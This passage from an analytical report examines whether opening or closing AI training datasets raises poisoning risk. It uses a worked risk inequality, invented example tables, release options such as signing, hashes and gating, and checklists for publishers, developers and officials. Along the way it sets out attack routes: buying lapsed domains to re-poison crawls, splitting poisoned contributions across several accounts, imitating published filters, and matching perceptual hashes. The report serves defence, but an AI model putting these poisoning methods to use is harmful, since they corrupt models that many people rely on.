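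Neither law requires a company to show anyone the records. Suppose the invented Northgate Bank records came from a contractor. The developer might state in the EU summary that it used data from private suppliers, and might name the contractor in the Californian one. Readers of both would still have no reason to suspect a problem with advice about savings accounts.

The EU summaries are more useful after someone has found a flaw elsewhere. If readers discover poison in a large public dataset, the summaries should show which companies trained on it, and customers can ask those companies what they did about it. But companies have to name only the large datasets, so they could easily leave out a smaller one like UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts.

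The list of domains might help attackers a little. If a company collected text from five million domains, a list of the top 10% would have 500,000 names, and some of those would be small sites whose registration could lapse. An attacker could buy a lapsed domain and hope the company collected text from it again for its next model. That is much less precise than using LAION's lists of individual images.

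### Why few reports of poisoning prove little

Apart from the DeepSeek case, there are hardly any public reports of outsiders poisoning a closed developer's data. That could mean that few people try, that companies stop them, or that nobody notices. The number of public reports depends on four things:

reports = attempts × share that get in × share found × share made public.

If any one of these is close to zero, so is the result. The table shows three invented companies that would look the same from outside.

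| Company | Attempts | Got into the data | Found by staff | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely attacked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well defended | 200 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unaware | 200 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

Attempts may be rare. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminals would bother, because ransomware and theft pay better and take less skill. But they consider governments the most likely attackers, and a government would have good reason to hide a success. The last column is also likely to be low for closed data, whatever the values in the others, because a company that finds poisoned data gains little by announcing it, while an outsider who finds it in a public dataset can build a reputation by reporting it.

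Companies could provide evidence to distinguish between these explanations without publishing their data. The number of poisoning attempts they had blocked would show whether anyone was trying. To learn how much gets past them, they would need to have someone plant harmless fake poison for staff to find. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar approach, in which the US government would organise exercises for private security companies to try to poison leading models. They also propose a centre where developers and security agencies could share incident reports, which might reveal cases that companies won't announce publicly.

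Even a small test would be informative. Suppose a security company planted 60 fakes and the developer's staff found them all. The staff would then probably miss less than 5% of poison of that kind, so a clean record would be some evidence that the data contained little of it. If they found only 15, a clean record would be very weak evidence. The results would apply only to tricks the security company had thought of, so it would have to repeat the test as new methods appeared. Independent auditors with private access to the data could also run the test.

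### Whether a paid team finds more than volunteers

A closed developer can argue that it doesn't need outside readers because it pays people to check the data. At a minute each, reading all the instruction examples for the larger thinking version of Olmo 3 would take 37,500 hours and cost about $1.1 million at $30 an hour. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but volunteers would probably never organise it. If a company had done that reading, and the data were five times harder to attack when closed, Anderson's model implies that outsiders would have to put in more than 150,000 hours before opening the dataset made an attacker's search harder.

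Staff can also see things that a published dataset may leave out. If they know which contractor wrote each record, they might notice that one person wrote every answer recommending Northgate. They can also test the trained model alongside the data, which helped Egler and colleagues' auditing model. They can do all this before release, when removing a bad record takes almost no effort.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, staff noticed during training that the model sometimes repeated details from made-up scenarios in one of Anthropic's own published experiments. They attributed this to transcripts of the experiment in the pretraining data, and trained the model further to correct it. Nobody had planted the transcripts as an attack, but staff with access to the data still caught text from the web changing the model's behaviour, and they did so by watching the model.

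However, an open developer can hire staff too. Ai2's employees can check its data before publication, and outsiders can check it again afterwards, so releasing a dataset adds potential checkers without removing any. Keeping the data closed improves the checking only if it brings in money that the company then spends on checking. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that commercial pressure alone will produce enough of that spending.

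A rich supplier's closed data may well be cleaner than a volunteer project's open data. A developer choosing between them has to ask the supplier how much of the data its staff read, what they were looking for, and whether anyone has tested its staff with planted records. A supplier that can't answer may have checked very little, in which case secrecy is most of its protection.

Paid staff often share the same tools and training, so they may all miss the same trick, and a manager who wants to launch on time can overrule them. Volunteers have more varied tools and training and don't answer to the company, but they read whichever parts of the data interest them.

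Nobody seems to have compared a developer's own staff with outsiders on the same data. An open developer could ask an independent group to plant harmless records in a dataset, give its staff a month to search before release and outsiders a month afterwards, and count how many each group found.

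## Choose what to publish and who may contribute

Opening a dataset can let in more poisoned data, because attackers may study the dataset or contribute to it. It can also let outsiders find poisoned data that the publisher's staff missed. Whether to publish depends on which effect is larger.

Let a be the chance that working poison, meaning enough of it to change how a model behaves, gets into the dataset. Let d be the chance that someone finds it before a developer trains on the data. The chance that poison reaches a model is then a(1 − d), and opening the dataset helps when

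a_open(1 − d_open) < a_closed(1 − d_closed).

Nobody knows these chances for any real dataset, so it is easier to set a_closed = 1 and express a_open relative to it. An a_open of 1.2 then means poison is 20% more likely to get in when the dataset is open.

The publisher's staff can check the data in either case. Suppose they do the same work whether or not it is published, and outsiders find a share p of the poison that staff miss. Then 1 − d_open = (1 − d_closed)(1 − p). The staff's contribution cancels out, and opening helps when

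p > 1 − 1/a_open.

A publisher therefore needs to know how much easier publication makes poisoning and how much poisoned data outsiders would find, but not how good its own staff are. Anderson's result, that openness can help attackers and defenders equally, is the case where these two effects cancel out.

### Three illustrations

All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Case | a_open | d if closed | d if open | Poison left if closed | Poison left if open | What would change the verdict |
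|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable but not writable | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | d_open below 0.42, or a_open above 1.4 |
| Open to contributions | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.50 | d_open above 0.77, or a_open below 1.4 |
| Poison nobody can see | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.18 | d_open above 0.18, or a_open below 1 |

Opening a dataset helps defenders more than attackers when people can read it but not add to it. Defenders break even if outsiders find just a sixth of what staff miss. There is little evidence to check the value of 1.2 against, but it roughly fits. Graf and colleagues made no significant gain by testing comments against published filters, and searching a corpus for planted text would save an attacker about one attempt in eight.

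Even that small increase applies only to later versions, since an attacker can't change a finished copy. If there will be no later version, a_open is 1 and anything outsiders find is a gain. But if the publisher releases web addresses without hashes, a_open could be far above 1.4. The value of d_open is a guess, because nobody has measured how much deliberate poison outsiders would find.

When strangers can contribute, opening the dataset does more harm than good in this example. Outsiders would have to find two thirds of what staff miss to make up for the extra poison. Alternatively, reviewers could bring a_open below 1.4 by keeping out just over half of the poison. The value of 3 is even less certain than 1.2, because it depends on who contributes and how well reviewers screen the contributions.

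If nobody can see the poison, as with the answers in *Phantom Transfer*, inspection doesn't help, and whether open or closed data is safer depends only on a_open. That attack didn't require the victim's data to be public, so a_open might well be 1, which would make the two equally safe. Outsiders could still make open data safer by training small models on it and questioning them. If a_open were 1.2, they would have to catch more than a sixth of the poison this way for open data to be safer than closed.

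### How many models a flaw reaches

If more developers would train on the open version than on the closed one, each side of the inequality has to be multiplied by the number of models trained on that version. For example, if only the publisher would use the closed dataset but four other developers would also use the open one, the readable-but-not-writable case gives 5 × 0.60 = 3.0 for the open dataset and 0.70 for the closed one.

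This makes openness look much worse than it is, because the other four developers would otherwise have trained on something else. If their alternatives were as risky as the closed dataset, the fair comparison would be 3.0 with the dataset open against 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 with it closed. Opening would do harm overall only if each alternative scored below about 0.58. Still, one successful attack on the open dataset would reach all five models. A popular dataset is also a more attractive target, which raises a_open.

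Data can spread from one dataset to many others. Ayrey found that 44% of the working credentials in Hugging Face's public datasets appeared in more than one dataset. One credential, which someone had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation that WildChat collected, ended up in 1,131 datasets. Poisoned records in a popular source could spread in the same way.

Models spread flaws too, because developers often build new models from existing ones. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 98,436 of 109,211 models back to 161 originals, an average of about 610 each. Poison in an original's training data may not affect every model built from it, but a publisher can't assume that it affects only one.

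Developers can also give some records extra weight by repeating them. *Mimir* (2026) describes a small language model trained on 161 datasets, ten of which supplied 66.5% of the tokens. One of those ten was an Ai2 Dolci instruction dataset, which the developers included twice in each pass through the data, so any poisoned record in it would also have appeared twice per pass.

Publishers can rarely count the models that use their data. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

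### Release forms between open and closed

A publisher can combine several of these arrangements, and can choose differently for each dataset.

| Release form | What it makes harder for attackers | What it costs defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, signed copy | Changing records after release | Storage, and a new signed version for each correction |
| Address list with hashes | Replacing the files at listed addresses | Good files that no longer match their hashes |
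| Reviewed contributions | Adding many poisoned records | Reviewers' time, and some honest contributors |
| Delayed release | Timing edits, and learning quickly what got in | Older data, and sometimes later public inspection |
| Gated access | Reading the data anonymously | Casual readers who might have found flaws |
| Private filter settings | Testing planted text before posting it | Outside tests of what the filter misses |
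| Access for chosen auditors | Reading the data at all | Most potential readers |

**Fixed, signed copies.** A publisher signs a dataset by combining the dataset's hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the publisher approved exactly those files. This would expose changes by an intruder who had found one of the leaked Hugging Face tokens, provided the publisher kept its signing key somewhere else. But a signature doesn't show that the records were clean when the publisher signed them.

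Few people sign what they upload unless they have to. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that users signed only 0.1% of the 2.02 million changes it examined on Hugging Face in 2023, and that fewer than a quarter of those signatures were valid. Maven Central, a site for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one that year. Only 72.9% of those signatures were valid, and most of the failures came from problems with how signers managed their keys.

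Tools for signing models have improved since then. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a signing standard that OpenSSF and Google have brought to two large model-sharing sites, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. Tools for signing datasets are further behind, and Google (2025) described extending its signing work to datasets as a future goal.

A publisher should also sign everything that comes with the records, including loading scripts and any file that sets how often to repeat each part of the dataset. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that altered templates supplied with a model, which a signature on the weights alone didn't cover. Signing the whole release would have prevented the attack, but publishers on open sites rarely do so.

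**Address lists with hashes.** Strict hash checks discard many harmless images that have changed. COYO-700M tries to avoid this with a perceptual hash, which still matches after small changes such as resizing. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash.

A publisher should also hash each file when it first collects it. If it waits until release, an attacker could replace the file first, and the publisher would then record the hash of the attacker's version as the correct one. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

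**Reviewed contributions.** OpenAssistant's moderators could delete everything a user had posted, which makes even weak review much more effective. Suppose an attacker wants 100 poisoned records in a dataset, and reviewers recognise 5% of the poisoned records they read. If they delete only those, the attacker needs to submit about 105. If they delete everything from an account once they recognise one poisoned record, an attacker using a single account has only a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 through.

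The attacker can avoid detection by submitting five records from each of several accounts. Each account has a 77% chance of escaping notice, so about 26 accounts would be enough. Review therefore works well only if accounts are hard to create. It also won't help much against poison that looks harmless, since reviewers may recognise none of it.

Some projects have no contributor accounts to check. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes a million chatbot conversations collected on a website that people could use without registering. The team published the text unprocessed and kept unsafe conversations for researchers to study. That makes the dataset useful for safety research, but developers should check it before training on it.

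**Delayed release.** Holding back a Wikipedia snapshot for a day would let editors undo most vandalism. The delay would help less with articles that few people watch, and it wouldn't help at all with edits that look fine to editors but affect a model.

If a developer publishes a model's data only after training, attackers can't use it against that model. But outsiders also can't find poison before training, so d_open is no higher than d_closed for that model. It would be better for defenders if the developer published the data first and waited before training. Argilla found UltraFeedback's scoring bug about eight weeks after release, so a developer who had waited two months could have avoided it. However, waiting delays the model's release and gives competitors the data before the model is trained.

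**Gated access.** *Hugging Face Gated Datasets* describes how publishers can require people to request access and give contact details, and can approve requests automatically or by hand. LAION gates Re-LAION-5B this way, so it has a list of people to warn, but an attacker can give a false name. LMSYS-Chat-1M's licence, as reproduced in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), forbids copying the data or giving it to third parties, but the conversation containing the exposed Amazon key still spread to other datasets.

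Researchers disagree about how much restricted access helps. *Phantom Transfer* published four clearly labelled poisoned datasets because the attack is so simple that restricting access would give little protection. It withheld the poisoned models. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data that might help attackers, but argued that publicising the attack would help defenders more than attackers.

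**Private filter settings.** Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers who knew how a filter worked could get past it. They list Zyphra's Zamba2 among the models with open data and a closed pipeline, so publishers can release records without releasing filters. However, attackers can still learn a good deal about a filter from the records. Anyone can compare a published corpus with Common Crawl, see which pages the filter kept, and train a program to imitate the filter. Keeping the settings private would slow an attacker, but probably wouldn't stop a capable one.

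**Access for chosen auditors.** A closed developer can let a few outsiders read its data under a confidentiality agreement. This barely changes a_open unless an auditor leaks the data, so almost anything the auditors find is a gain. But the auditors may all miss the same tricks, and the developer could show them different data from what it trained on. There doesn't seem to be a public example of a leading closed developer letting outsiders search all its training data for poison.

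### Three cases for releasing a whole model

Zingg and colleagues work through three examples of choosing how much of a model to release. In the first, users want to run the model on their own computers and customise it. They need the weights, but can't use the training data to verify that the model is safe. Publishing the data could expose the developer to lawsuits, and publishing the pipeline might help attackers, so Zingg and colleagues suggest releasing only the weights.

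In the second example, users have little technical expertise and won't host or modify the model. They would gain little from openness and might suffer from attacks it makes easier, so a closed release may suit them best.

The third example is a country where a government auditor must approve every model. A fully open model would be easy to inspect, but a closed developer could give the auditor private access and allow unannounced checks that it still serves the approved model. Zingg and colleagues warn that people may trust government approval too much, because auditors can't currently confirm that the weights were produced from the data they inspected. Attested training could eventually make that possible.

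These examples make sense for whole models but are less useful for deciding about a dataset. They mostly cover benefits to the model's own users, while a published dataset also helps other developers, who can check it before training on it. In the second example, the danger comes largely from attacks that use the weights, so a developer could keep the weights closed and still publish some of the data.

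Zingg and colleagues know of no notable closed-weight model with fully open data or an open pipeline. But a developer can publish just part of its data. Anthropic, for example, has released some human preference ratings while keeping its models closed. An instruction dataset is a good candidate for release, because a team can read all of it and it contains much less web text that might lead to lawsuits.

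### What the government guidance covers

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice on protecting AI data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends neither open nor closed data, and the advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure "are encouraged" to review it.

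The most useful recommendations concern changes to data after someone has collected it:

- Publishers of address lists should attach hashes for users to check, and should periodically download the files again to look for changes.
- Publishers should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision.
- Developers should keep their data in a signed database that records every change. If the database fails its check before a training run, they should stop and investigate.

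The agencies have less to offer against poison that is present from the start. They want publishers to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material, and suppliers to certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly sign the second statement even if its dataset were full of poison that nobody had noticed. The agencies acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data. They suggest that suppliers provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. A customer would learn much more from that evidence than from a certificate.

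The agencies' suggestion to outnumber a small amount of poison with clean data now looks doubtful for some attacks. Clean data weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer* but did little against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, so developers can't rely on it unless they know which kind of poison they face.

The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until there is some way to establish trust in it. Following this advice strictly would stop many small developers from pretraining a model. They could start from someone else's model, but would then have to trust its developer's checks.

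### A procedure for the publisher

1. Decide separately who may read the data and who may add to it. Do this for each dataset, since an instruction dataset and a web corpus may need different answers.
2. List everyone who could have written or changed the records, including other models and the sources of reused datasets. Hash files as you collect them.
3. Plant some harmless fake poison and see how much of it your staff find. Remove the fakes before release.
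4. Publish a fixed copy if you have the legal right to do so and the data contains no private or dangerous material. If you can publish only addresses, include hashes.
5. If you accept contributions, make accounts hard to create in bulk, limit how much each can add, and delete everything from an account caught submitting poison. Put new records in a separate version and hold it for review.
6. Sign the whole release, say where to report flaws, and publish a list of changes with each correction. Use a gate if being able to warn users matters more than attracting casual readers.

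### A procedure for the developer

1. Compare the datasets you could actually use. Ask each supplier who wrote the records, how many its staff read, and how they did on planted fakes. Don't treat a lack of reported flaws as evidence that a dataset is clean.
2. Download a named version and check its hash or signature. Stop if the check fails.
3. Read a random sample, and look more closely at instruction data and anything you plan to repeat.
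4. Train a small model on any dataset that could strongly affect behaviour, and compare its answers with those of a model trained on other data.
5. Record exactly which data you used and how often you repeated it. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that makes compact fingerprints of datasets, so a developer can compare them later without storing every copy.
6. Save the model before each later stage of training, so that you can repeat the stage if someone finds poison. Follow the publisher's corrections, and decide in advance what would make you retrain.

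### A procedure for the official

1. Name the attacker the rule is meant to stop. Hashes and signatures work against outsiders who change data after collection, but a dishonest developer can sign poisoned data.
2. Start with cheap requirements that apply to both open and closed data, such as signed versions and a private record of every dataset used. Maven Central's experience suggests that people will sign when they have to, but check that the signatures are valid.
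3. Ask for the results of tests with planted records. A certificate that the data is clean is worth little without them.
4. If a developer can't publish its data, arrange for several auditors with different methods to read it. State in any approval what they couldn't verify, especially whether the data they saw produced the model.
5. Before requiring publication, ask developers which data they would withdraw or replace. Don't require them to accept public contributions, and allow them to keep filter settings private if auditors can test the filters.
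6. Review the rule regularly. A much better poison scanner, or attested training for large models, would strengthen the case for requiring open data.
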